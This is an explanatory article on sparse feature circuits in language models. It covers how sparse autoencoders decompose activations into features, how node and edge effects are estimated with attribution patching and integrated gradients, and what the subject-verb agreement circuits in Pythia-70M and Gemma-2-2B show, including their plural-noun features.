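# Sparse feature circuits in language models: how features are linked across layers, and why the links can be dense

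## Language models, features and sparse autoencoders

A sparse feature circuit is a graph that explains one behaviour of a language model, such as its choice of "are" over "is" after "The parents". The nodes are features, which are directions in the model's activations that tend to represent something a person can name, like a plural noun or the start of a relative clause. The edges are estimates of how much one feature affects the output through another. These graphs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. The aim is an explanation short enough to read. Published circuits often come close to this in their number of nodes, which may be below a hundred, but have too many edges because features in one layer can connect to many features in the next.

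### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It first looks up each token in a learned table, the embedding, to get a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Pythia-70M has six layers and Gemma-2-2B has 26; both are small open models used in much circuit research. The numbers at any point in this process are called the model's activations.

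Every layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. For every token, each attention head computes a set of weights over that token and the earlier ones, then copies a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the token's own position. In "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb has to agree with "athlete", which is four words before "like", and only attention can bring information about "athlete" to the last position. The other sublayer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are the MLP's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the vector has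 entries.

Neither sublayer replaces the vector it receives. Each one adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step for layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has made its addition. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, normalisation.) Follow the recursion back to the start and $h_\ell$ turns out to be the token's embedding plus the output of every sublayer so far. This running sum is the residual stream.

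The usual picture of the residual stream, from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), is a channel through which all layers communicate. Whatever a sublayer adds stays in the sum until a later sublayer cancels it, so a direction that marks a plural noun in layer 2 may still be there unchanged in layer 5. The channel is also crowded. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers.

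### Why single neurons are hard to read

Researchers can try to find out what a language model represents by looking at the text that activates each neuron, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A reader could learn very little from a circuit diagram with that neuron as a node, even if the diagram were correct.

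One explanation is superposition: the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a tiny network that did this when it had to fit five features into two dimensions. When all five features were usually present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The overlap causes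 interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, so the interference does little harm.

Whether large models work this way is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. Neurons can mix meanings without any crowding at all. Bricken and colleagues give a case with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the muddled neuron. (The early verdict on neurons may also have been too harsh, since more recent work finds MLP neurons easier to interpret than it implied.)

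### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts lie along overlapping directions, the task is to recover those directions from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network designed to do this. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports an early application of SAEs to language models. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to eight billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and obtained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

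Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write what an SAE does to an activation vector $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a unit vector giving the direction of feature *i* (many papers call features "latents"). The nonnegative number $f_i(x)$ is that feature's activation value on the current token. The vector $b$ is a constant offset. The last term, $\epsilon(x)$, is the SAE error, which is the part of $x$ that the other terms fail to reproduce. Including it makes the equation exact, so Marks and colleagues can put an SAE's features into a circuit, with the error as a separate node, without assuming that the features account for the whole activation.

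An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes the activation values, in the simplest design as $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E(x - b) + b_E)$, where the matrix $W_E$ and the offset $b_E$ are learned. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation value and adds up the results. A dictionary normally has far more features than $x$ has dimensions (64 times as many in the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M), so the same vector can be rebuilt in infinitely many ways. To favor those that use few features, the standard training loss adds a penalty to the squared length of the error. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the activation values, and it pushes most of them to zero. The number of features with a nonzero value on a token is called the L0 and is usually reported as an average over many tokens.

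As a toy example of the trade-off, suppose the activation is $x = (1.2,\ 1.7)$, with no offset and $\lambda = 0.1$. The dictionary has four directions: $v_1 = (1, 0)$, $v_2 = (0, 1)$, $v_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $v_4 = (-0.8, 0.6)$.

| Features in use | Activation values | L0 | Squared error | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ and $v_2$ | 1.2 and 1.7 | 2 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| $v_3$ and $v_4$ | 2.08 and 0.06 | 2 | 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
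| $v_3$ alone | 2.08 | 1 | 0.0036 | 0.208 | 0.2116 |
| $v_3$ alone, turned down | 2.03 | 1 | 0.0061 | 0.203 | 0.2091 |

Two of the descriptions are exact, but both have a higher loss than $v_3$ alone. In the third row, the leftover, $(-0.048,\ 0.036)$, becomes SAE error. It lies exactly along $v_4$, so the dictionary contains a feature for it, but switching that feature on would add 0.006 to the penalty and remove only 0.0036 of error. The last row shows shrinkage, a known defect of this kind of penalty in which the loss falls further if the SAE gives $v_3$ a value below its actual strength.

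The TopK rule avoids shrinkage by dropping the penalty. The encoder keeps its *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, which caps the L0 directly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) compared TopK with other activation functions on GPT-4, at 128 active features per token, and found that TopK did less damage to the model's predictions for the same reconstruction error. But a fixed *k* uses as many features on a token that carries little information as on one that carries a lot. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) therefore applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens. At an average of 32 features per token, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than plain TopK on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

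In real SAEs, the error is large enough to affect the model's predictions. The residual-stream SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M have an average L0 between 54 and 108, depending on the layer, and capture 85% to 96% of the variance in the activations. Yet replacing the true activation with the reconstruction at a single layer raises the model's prediction loss by 0.24 to 0.58. Training does not label the features. People label them afterwards by looking at the texts on which each feature is most active. Crowdworkers recruited by Marks and colleagues rated SAE features as significantly more interpretable than neurons.

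### Splitting and absorption

The number of features that represent a concept depends partly on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64, a scheme for writing binary data as letters and digits, in their dictionary of 512 features. In a dictionary of 4,096, they found three: one responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. At 16,384 there were many more. This effect, called feature splitting, need not harm interpretation, because each of the resulting features may still have a clear meaning. But a concept that would be one node in a circuit with a small dictionary can become several nodes with a larger one.

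Feature absorption is harder to notice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, examined an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B with a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most tokens that begin with that letter but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word fired instead and carried the first-letter information. The "short" feature's direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's did, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. When the experimenters removed that component from the "short" feature, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

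The sparsity penalty causes this absorption. Every "short" starts with S, so an SAE that folds the letter into the word's feature can reconstruct the activation just as well with one active feature instead of two. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause in a toy setting with four known features and a four-feature SAE. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, the SAE's version of feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present. They also found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested. A feature's absence from a circuit is therefore only weak evidence that the concept is absent.

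### A separate dictionary for each layer

An SAE learns from activations at one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer or the output of one MLP. To cover a whole model, researchers usually train a separate SAE for each place. Marks and colleagues trained separate SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream in each of Pythia-70M's six layers, plus one for the embeddings, 19 in total. For Gemma-2-2B, they used SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that covers the same three places in all 26 layers, and chose ones with 16,384 features and an L0 near 100.

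Each of these SAEs minimises a loss on its own layer's activations. That loss has no term comparing features across layers, so nothing makes the SAEs of two layers learn the same features, even where the residual stream carries the same direction through both. One SAE may have a single plural-noun feature while the next layer's SAE splits the concept into three features, or absorbs part of it into features for particular words. Even on a single layer, according to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs that differ only in their random seed often share fewer than half of their features, although frequent and clear-cut features tend to be more stable.

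### Circuits

A circuit is a part of a model's computation that accounts for some behaviour. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the model's full computational graph, containing only the nodes and connections that jointly produce the behaviour. This definition does not specify what the nodes should be.

Early work on transformers described circuits made of attention heads. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* studied models with no MLPs and at most two layers, and found pairs of heads that continue a repeated sequence. Suppose a text has mentioned "Marie Curie" and now reaches "Marie" again. A head in the first layer has already added some information about the preceding token to each position. At the new "Marie", a head in the second layer uses this information to attend to the earlier "Curie", which followed a "Marie", and raises the probability of "Curie" as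 the next token. The second head, called an induction head, depends on the first, so induction heads appear only in models with at least two attention layers.

Researchers later drew circuits over attention heads and whole MLP sublayers in larger models, and over single neurons. Marks and colleagues objected that these units are mostly polysemantic, so a graph of them shows where a computation happens but doesn't make clear what it is about. Their circuits instead use SAE features and SAE errors as nodes, with edges that estimate indirect effects. This makes the search much larger. Pythia-70M's 19 dictionaries contain more than 600,000 features in total, any of which could be a node at any token position, and there are billions of possible edges.

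## How a sparse feature circuit is computed

There are billions of possible edges, too many to test one at a time. Marks and colleagues first estimate the importance of every node, discard the unimportant ones, and then score the edges among the rest. They first described the algorithm in a March 2024 preprint, which covered only Pythia-70M. The final version, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, adds Gemma-2-2B and computes the edges differently.

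The algorithm needs a model with its SAEs, some inputs that bring out the behaviour, and a metric, which is a single number calculated from the model's output. For subject-verb agreement, the inputs come in pairs that differ only in whether a noun is singular or plural. One member of the pair, the clean input, might be "The teacher", and the other, the patch input, "The teachers". The metric is then

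$$m(x) = \log P(\text{are} \mid x) - \log P(\text{is} \mid x),$$

which is negative when the model prefers "is" and positive when it prefers "are". The pairs follow four templates:

| Template | Clean input | Patch input | Correct verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | The parent | are, is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | The athlete that the manager | like, likes |
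| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | The athletes that the managers like | does, do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | The secretary near the cars | have, has |

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reuse this benchmark in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using 300 pairs per template to find a circuit and 40 to test it.

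### Making features part of the computation

A language model has no variable for "plural noun". To create one, Marks and colleagues replace the activation $x$, wherever they have an SAE, with the SAE's exact decomposition of it into features, offset and error. The model's output does not change, but the computation now passes through the activation values $f_i$ and the error $\epsilon$. An experimenter can therefore set any of these to a new value, and standard software can calculate how sensitive the output is to each.

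The error is defined as $x$ minus the SAE's reconstruction, which causes a problem when calculating the sensitivities (the gradients). If the software differentiates through this definition, a small increase in a feature raises the reconstruction and lowers the error by the same amount. Their sum doesn't change, so every feature gets a gradient of zero. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating the error as a constant, which is called a stop gradient. On its own, that would distort the gradients of nodes earlier in the model, so they also copy the gradient from the SAE's output directly to its input. Each feature's gradient is then $\nabla_x m \cdot v_i$, which is how fast the metric changes as the activation moves in that feature's direction.

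### Scoring the nodes

The score that the algorithm tries to estimate is the indirect effect. For a node $a$, it is

$$\mathrm{IE}(m; a; x_{\text{clean}}, x_{\text{patch}}) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

The "do" notation comes from causal inference and means that the experimenter forces $a$ to take a value, here the one it has on the patch input. Suppose $m$ is −3 on "The teacher", and a plural-noun feature has the value 0 there and 4 on "The teachers". The experimenter runs "The teacher" again with this one feature set to 4 and recomputes all later layers. If $m$ rises to −1.8, the feature's indirect effect is 1.2.

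This procedure, activation patching, takes a separate run of the model for every node, which is too slow for hundreds of thousands of features. The simplest substitute is attribution patching, which assumes that the metric responds to the node in a straight line:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = \nabla_a m\big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

The estimate multiplies the slope at the clean value by the size of the change. One forward pass on each input gives all the values, and one backward pass gives all the slopes, so three passes are enough to estimate the effect of every node in the model. In the example, a slope of 0.25 would give an estimate of 0.25 × 4 = 1.0, compared with a true effect of 1.2.

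The straight-line assumption can fail badly. Imagine that a node has no influence until its value exceeds 1, after which every unit adds one unit to the metric. If the node goes from 0 to 3, the true effect is 2. But the slope at 0 is zero, so attribution patching gives an estimate of zero. The remedy that Marks and colleagues use, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points between the two values:

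$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha) a_{\text{patch}}}\right)(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

They use $N = 10$ steps, with $\alpha = 0, 0.1, \ldots, 0.9$. In the example, the ten points are $3, 2.7, 2.4, \ldots, 0.3$. The slope is 1 at the seven points above 1 and 0 at the other three. The average slope is 0.7, which gives an estimate of 2.1, close to the true value.

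The improvement takes more than ten times the computation. Moving one node to an intermediate value also changes everything computed after it, so a node and its descendants need separate runs. Nodes that don't depend on each other can share a run, so the algorithm goes through the model one location at a time, taking ten steps at each.

Marks and colleagues tested whether the extra computation was necessary by comparing both estimates with exact indirect effects on 30 inputs from the relative-clause template. Attribution patching was accurate for most features and SAE errors, but it underestimated the effects of nodes in the layer 0 MLP and in the residual stream of the early layers. Integrated gradients did much better on those nodes. The linear approximation in attribution patching is probably least accurate there because early nodes have the largest number of nonlinear steps between them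 and the output. The published circuits use integrated gradients to estimate node effects.

Attribution patching has other known weaknesses. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists several from earlier work, including slopes measured where the model behaves differently from how it behaves after the patch (as in the example above) and positive and negative contributions that cancel. Another comes from the softmax function in attention, which makes a head's weights add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. The circuit found also depends on the choice of estimator. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of attention heads and MLPs with two methods, one based on integrated gradients and one, relevance patching, that replaces the gradient with a different rule for passing importance backwards. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an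 average overlap of only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical, while the integrated-gradients circuits of two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Marks and colleagues did not make an equivalent comparison for SAE features, but their circuits probably depend on the estimator too.

The algorithm then averages each node's score over the examples and keeps the nodes whose average has an absolute value above a threshold, $T_N$. Using the absolute value keeps nodes that push the model towards the wrong verb as well as those that push it towards the right one.

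### Scoring the edges

An edge from an upstream node $u$ to a downstream node $d$ should measure how much $u$ affects the metric *by way of* $d$. There may be other nodes between them, and $u$ may act on $d$ through those too. If the edge included these detours, the same influence would appear twice in the graph, once on the direct edge and once on the edges of the detour. Marks and colleagues therefore define the edge's weight as the effect on the metric of setting $d$ to the value it would have if $u$ took its patch value while all the nodes in between, the set $M$, kept their clean values. The estimate is

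$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(m; e) = \nabla_d m\big|_{d_{\text{clean}}}\;\nabla_{u,\,\text{stop}(M)}\, d\,\big|_{u_{\text{clean}}}\,(u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}}),$$

where "stop(M)" means that the gradient calculation treats the nodes in $M$ as constants.

The weight of an edge between two features is the product of three numbers. Suppose the upstream feature is 2.0 higher on the patch input than on the clean one. Each unit of it adds 0.5 to the downstream feature, so the downstream feature rises by 1.0. Each unit of the downstream feature adds 0.3 to the metric. The edge's weight is therefore 2.0 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.30.

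The upstream feature may also affect the downstream one through a feature in an MLP. If each unit of the upstream feature adds 0.4 to the MLP feature, and each unit of the MLP feature adds 0.5 to the downstream feature, this route adds another 0.2 per upstream unit. The full gradient is then 0.7, and using it would give the edge a weight of 0.42. Holding the MLP feature constant brings the weight back to 0.30.

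In the preprint, Marks and colleagues removed detours from an edge between the residual streams of neighbouring layers by calculating the full gradient and then subtracting, for every node in between, the product of the gradient into it and the gradient out of it (in general, a product of Jacobians). In the example that is 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, the same answer. The two rules agree in Pythia-70M because its attention and MLP sublayers work in parallel, so neither feeds the other within a layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the MLP's input includes the output of attention in the same layer. The preprint's rule would therefore subtract an influence that goes from $u$ to attention, then to the MLP and then to $d$ twice, once for the attention node and once for the MLP node.

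To compute the link between features in the residual streams of neighbouring layers, the method holds constant all the features and errors of the attention and MLP outputs between them. The upstream feature can then affect the downstream one only through the residual stream itself. The link therefore depends on how closely the upstream feature's direction matches the direction to which the downstream SAE's encoder responds, and not on what the layer's attention and MLP compute.

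An SAE error is a vector, with 512 entries in Pythia-70M, so the obvious way to calculate an edge into it would take a backward pass for each entry. Marks and colleagues use only two passes. The first computes the gradient of the metric with respect to the error. They then hold this gradient constant, take its dot product with the error to get a single number, and run the second pass from that number back to the upstream nodes.

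The edge formula is cruder than the node scores because it takes gradients only at the clean input. If a feature is inactive on that input, the gradient through its encoder's ReLU is usually zero, so every edge into the feature gets a weight of zero, even if the patch would activate it. For example, if the clean input is "The teacher", a plural-noun feature in a late layer may have no incoming edges, but it may have several if the pair is reversed. If a dataset contains pairs in both directions, the edge weights are averaged over the two cases.

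The accuracy check against exact effects covered only nodes. For edges, the closest evidence comes from an older method that works with attention heads and MLPs. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares estimated and exact edge effects and finds a weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$), with estimates about twice as large as the exact effects. For the edge with the largest estimate, the metric rose quickly near the clean value and then levelled off, so the initial slope overstated the effect. Estimates for SAE features may be more accurate, but their edge weights are still best treated as approximate.

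The last step keeps the edges whose absolute weight is above a second threshold, $T_E$. By this stage there are few pairs of nodes to check. The Pythia-70M circuit for agreement across a relative clause, for example, has 86 nodes, which can form at most 3,655 pairs. Marks and colleagues set $T_N = 0.1$ and $T_E = 0.01$ for this circuit, and in all their agreement circuits $T_E$ is about a tenth of $T_N$. They chose the thresholds by hand, aiming for few enough nodes for a person to label but enough to show the full range of feature types. The number of edges in a published circuit therefore depends partly on this choice, since raising $T_E$ would remove edges without changing the nodes.

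### Combining positions and examples

The agreement sentences follow templates, so the word at a given position has the same grammatical role in every example from one template. Marks and colleagues therefore treat each position separately and average the effect of each node and edge over the examples. A feature that is active on both the subject and the last word of the relative clause appears as two nodes, each with its own edges.

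Token positions don't line up across ordinary texts, so the method adds up a feature's effects over all the positions in a text and then averages over texts. The feature then appears in the circuit once. If a feature has an effect of 0.4 at one position and 0.2 at another, it gets 0.6 for that text. Effects with opposite signs can cancel. For example, effects of 0.3 and −0.3 sum to zero, and the feature drops out of the circuit.

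Inputs from ordinary text also have no natural partner to serve as a patch input. The algorithm then uses zero as the patch value, and the indirect effect becomes the change in the metric when the node is switched off. Marks and colleagues used this variant to find the features behind a biased classifier before editing it, and to build circuits for thousands of behaviours that no person had picked out. To find these behaviours, they collected tokens that Pythia-70M predicted correctly and confidently, leaving out those that merely completed a repeat of an earlier pair of tokens. A clustering algorithm grouped the tokens by the model's internal activity, and each group got its own circuit. One group contained tokens that continued a sequence, such as a "4" after steps 1, 2 and 3. Its circuit combined general features for counting upwards with narrow ones that recognise a repeated pattern around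 a particular number.

A circuit averaged over examples describes them well only if their individual circuits overlap. Li and Subramani measured this overlap by building a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task and checking how much of it recurred in at least half of the others. The median was 88.6% when the nodes were attention heads and MLPs, but 3.9% when they were individual MLP neurons. They also report preliminary evidence that using features as nodes doesn't solve the problem of low overlap. A feature circuit averaged over many inputs could therefore combine parts that seldom occur together.

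### Faithfulness and completeness

Each node's score comes from changing that node alone, so the scores can miss how the nodes in a circuit act together. Suppose two features both signal a plural subject, and either one is enough for the model to predict "are". Switching off one has no effect, so both get a score of zero, even though switching off both would change the verb. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), which proposes a way to improve the estimates, also notes that accurate estimates for single components do not imply that the whole circuit is faithful. The circuit's faithfulness has to be tested separately.

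The test used by Marks and colleagues removes everything outside the circuit $C$ and measures how much of the model's performance survives. Removal here means mean ablation, which sets a node to its average value over the dataset at that token position. The ablated model still receives whatever is common to all the sentences, such as the fact that a verb comes next, but not whether this particular subject is plural. Faithfulness is

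$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $m(C)$ is the average metric with only the circuit intact, $m(M)$ is the average for the full model, and $m(\emptyset)$ is the average with every node ablated. If the full model scores 5, the fully ablated one 1 and the circuit 3, faithfulness is 0.5.

Completeness is the faithfulness of everything *except* the circuit, and its ideal value is 0. A high value means that the rest of the model can do the task without the circuit, so the circuit leaves out parts of the model that matter for the task.

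Marks and colleagues varied $T_N$ to get circuits of different sizes and tested each one on sentences not used to find it. For comparison, they ran the same algorithm with neurons as nodes.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Features and SAE errors that explain most of the performance | about 100 | about 500 |
| Neurons that explain half of it | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| Features to ablate before performance disappears | a few | a few |
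| Neurons to ablate for the same effect | hundreds | thousands |

Part of this large gap comes from how the comparison was set up. An SAE error counts as one node although it is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so it can't be fairly compared with a neuron, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the residual stream errors badly disrupted the model and limited the faithfulness that a circuit of any size could reach. Removing only the errors of the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. The completeness result does not have this weakness, since ablating a few nodes eliminated the model's performance even with all the SAE errors left in place. The gap also depends on which neurons are used. Marks and colleagues used the individual entries of the sublayer outputs and the residual stream, while Arora and colleagues got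 circuits about 100 times smaller by using the neurons inside the MLPs.

The evaluation leaves out the first third of each circuit, because nodes in the early layers tend to respond to specific words and the test sentences contain different words from those used to find the circuit. (In the preprint, which covered only Pythia-70M, the evaluation started at layer 2.) The headline circuit sizes are averages over the four templates. For agreement across a relative clause, the circuits that Marks and colleagues labelled by hand have 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B. Both have a faithfulness of only 0.21, which means they account for about a fifth of the behaviour.

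Features selected for their large effects also seem easier to label. On a scale from 0 to 100 for interpretability, human raters gave random SAE features an average of 52.8 and gave an average of 62.3 to the 30 features with the largest effects on agreement across a relative clause. The raters came from an online community of machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and a less specialised group might have disagreed more.

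Mean ablation is also a fairly lenient test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares it with causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies the swap should make no difference. In early experiments, one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was, on its own, much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

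### The edges remain untested

Faithfulness and completeness depend only on which nodes are in the circuit. When Marks and colleagues ablate everything else, the remaining nodes still influence one another through all of the model's weights, including every connection that fell below $T_E$. Adding or removing edges in the circuit diagram therefore changes neither score.

The scores are therefore evidence that about 100 nodes are enough for most of the behaviour *when all the connections among them are available*. They don't show how many of those connections are necessary. A circuit of 86 densely connected nodes might work just as well with a tenth of its edges, or it might fail without the weak edges that the threshold removed.

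Testing an edge means cutting the connection between two nodes while leaving both nodes in place. The downstream node then receives an altered value from one upstream node and normal values from the others. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses this kind of test, replacing the values carried by edges outside a circuit with values from other inputs and comparing the result with 100 random sets of edges of the same size. All 75 circuits in the study outperformed every random set they were compared with.

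Another option is to work with models whose true circuit is known in advance. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used 16 such synthetic cases and one real task, and counted the differences between the recovered graph and the true one. Its method finds edges by regression, predicting each component's activation from earlier components with a penalty that sets weak links to zero. It matched the accuracy of intervention-based methods with much less computation. However, that comparison used ordinary model components. No true circuit is known for SAE features, so Yin and colleagues evaluated those circuits with a qualitative case study and by checking whether they helped with a classification task.

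Arora and colleagues come closest to testing edges on the agreement sentences themselves, using MLP neurons as nodes. They started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, kept only the strongest edges, and dropped any neuron left without incoming or outgoing edges. About 100,000 edges were enough to reach a faithfulness above 80%. But they define the ablation as acting on the dropped neurons, so two remaining neurons stay connected even if the edge between them was dropped.

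## The subject-verb agreement circuits and their plural-noun features

The best-known example of dense connections in a feature circuit comes from subject-verb agreement. An English verb in the present tense has to match its subject in number, but a model can't follow this rule reliably by using the nearest noun. The four templates that Marks and colleagues use differ in how much this matters.

In the simple template and the one within a relative clause, the subject comes right before the verb. In the other two, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause separates the subject from the verb. "The athlete that the managers like" needs a singular verb, "does", although the nearest noun, "managers", is plural.

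The two sentences in a pair differ only in the subject's number, so a feature that responds equally strongly to "managers" in both gets a score of zero, however active it is. The circuits therefore show how the model handles the subject's number and leave out much of its other processing of the sentence.

### Agreement across a relative clause

Marks and colleagues examine this template most closely, using the hand-labelled circuits of 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B, both with a faithfulness of 0.21. They illustrate it with "The girl that the teacher sees" and "The girls that the teacher sees", which should be followed by "has" and "have" respectively.

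In Pythia-70M, features in the embeddings and early layers detect a plural noun at the word "girls". At the next word, "that", other features detect the start of a relative clause. At "sees", the last word of the clause, attention brings in the number of the main subject, "girls". Features in layers 4 and 5 then promote the matching verb form.

Marks and colleagues describe two pathways for subject-verb agreement. In the first, features detect the number of the main subject and then promote matching verbs in general. The second starts the same way but also uses features that detect the boundaries of relative clauses and prepositional phrases, which help move the number information to the end of the clause. These boundary detectors must also carry some information about number. A feature that responded only to the word "that" would have the same value for singular and plural subjects, so it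 would have no effect and would not be in the circuit. A label such as "relative pronoun" therefore describes when a feature fires but not how its strength varies with the subject.

Gemma-2-2B has both pathways and a third kind of feature, the noun phrase number tracker. A tracker detects whether the main noun of a phrase is singular or plural and stays active until the phrase ends, except on intervening phrases of the opposite number. It promotes the matching verb form at every position, most strongly at the last word of the phrase. The trackers are in the residual stream, mainly in layers 11 to 18. Because the method treats each token position separately, one tracker can appear as several nodes, which partly explains why Gemma's circuit is larger.

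### How many nodes detect number

Of the 86 nodes in the Pythia-70M circuit, 56 detect noun number: 48 features and 8 SAE errors. The other 30 detect clause boundaries or promote verb forms. Almost two thirds of the circuit is therefore concerned with a single two-way distinction, whether the subject is singular or plural. (The 8 errors are less certain members of the group. Nobody can read the meaning of an SAE error directly, so Marks and colleagues assigned them by their position in the circuit.)

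The number detectors come from the embeddings and from the MLP outputs and residual stream of layers 0 to 4. Each of these 11 places has its own SAE, and they average more than four number detectors each.

Having four number features in each place instead of one would allow 16 times as many edges between them. The algorithm in the preprint by Marks and colleagues draws edges only between neighbouring places: from the residual stream to the next attention or MLP output, from there back into the residual stream, and from the residual stream of one layer to that of the next. The 11 places form 15 such pairs. With one number feature in each place, the circuit could have at most 15 edges between number features. With four in each place, each pair could have 16 edges, for a total of 240. The actual number depends on how many of these exceed the edge threshold.

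### The other three circuits

In both models, the circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase shares more than 85% of its features with the relative-clause circuit, and many of the shared features detect both prepositions and relative pronouns. The models therefore seem to treat "near the cars" and "that the managers like" as the same kind of interruption between a subject and its verb.

The comparison is easiest to interpret for Pythia-70M, where Marks and colleagues used the same thresholds for both circuits. For Gemma-2-2B, they used a node threshold of 0.073 for the relative clause circuit and 0.5 for the prepositional phrase circuit. At the higher threshold, only one node remained before layer 13. When two circuits differ this much in size, the larger one can contain nearly all of the smaller one and still have many other features.

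The circuits for the two templates without an interruption overlap less with these. They are simpler, with number detectors in the early layers feeding features in the later layers that promote singular or plural verbs. These later features respond to anything that predicts a particular verb form. Many of the number detectors and verb promoters also appear in the relative-clause circuit, but the simpler circuits don't need features that detect a clause boundary.

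### The claim that plural-noun features interact densely

The description of these circuits as dense comes from *SCALAR* by Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), which proposes a score for how many connections between two SAEs a model needs. They introduce the idea with Figure 11 of the paper by Marks and colleagues, in which several "plural nouns" features in different layers "interact densely".

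In the ICLR version of the paper by Marks and colleagues, Figure 11 shows Pythia-70M's circuit for simple agreement, with a node threshold of 0.2 and an edge threshold of 0.02. In the preprint, Figure 11 shows the relative-clause circuit instead, with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.01. Fillingham and colleagues cite the paper with the date 2025, so they probably mean the simple-agreement circuit.

Both diagrams show each feature as a rectangle and each SAE error as a triangle. Blue nodes and edges make the model more likely to choose the correct verb, red ones make it less likely to, and darker nodes have larger effects. Marks and colleagues labelled every feature and chose not to merge those with similar roles, so a label such as "plural nouns" can appear repeatedly in one diagram.

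Simple agreement is a good place to look for such repetition. In "The parents", the subject is the last word, so its number doesn't have to move to another position. The number detectors and verb promoters can all read from the residual stream at that position, which gives a feature in one layer a direct route to similar features in the next. In the relative-clause circuit, however, attention has to carry the number from one position to another before the model can use it.

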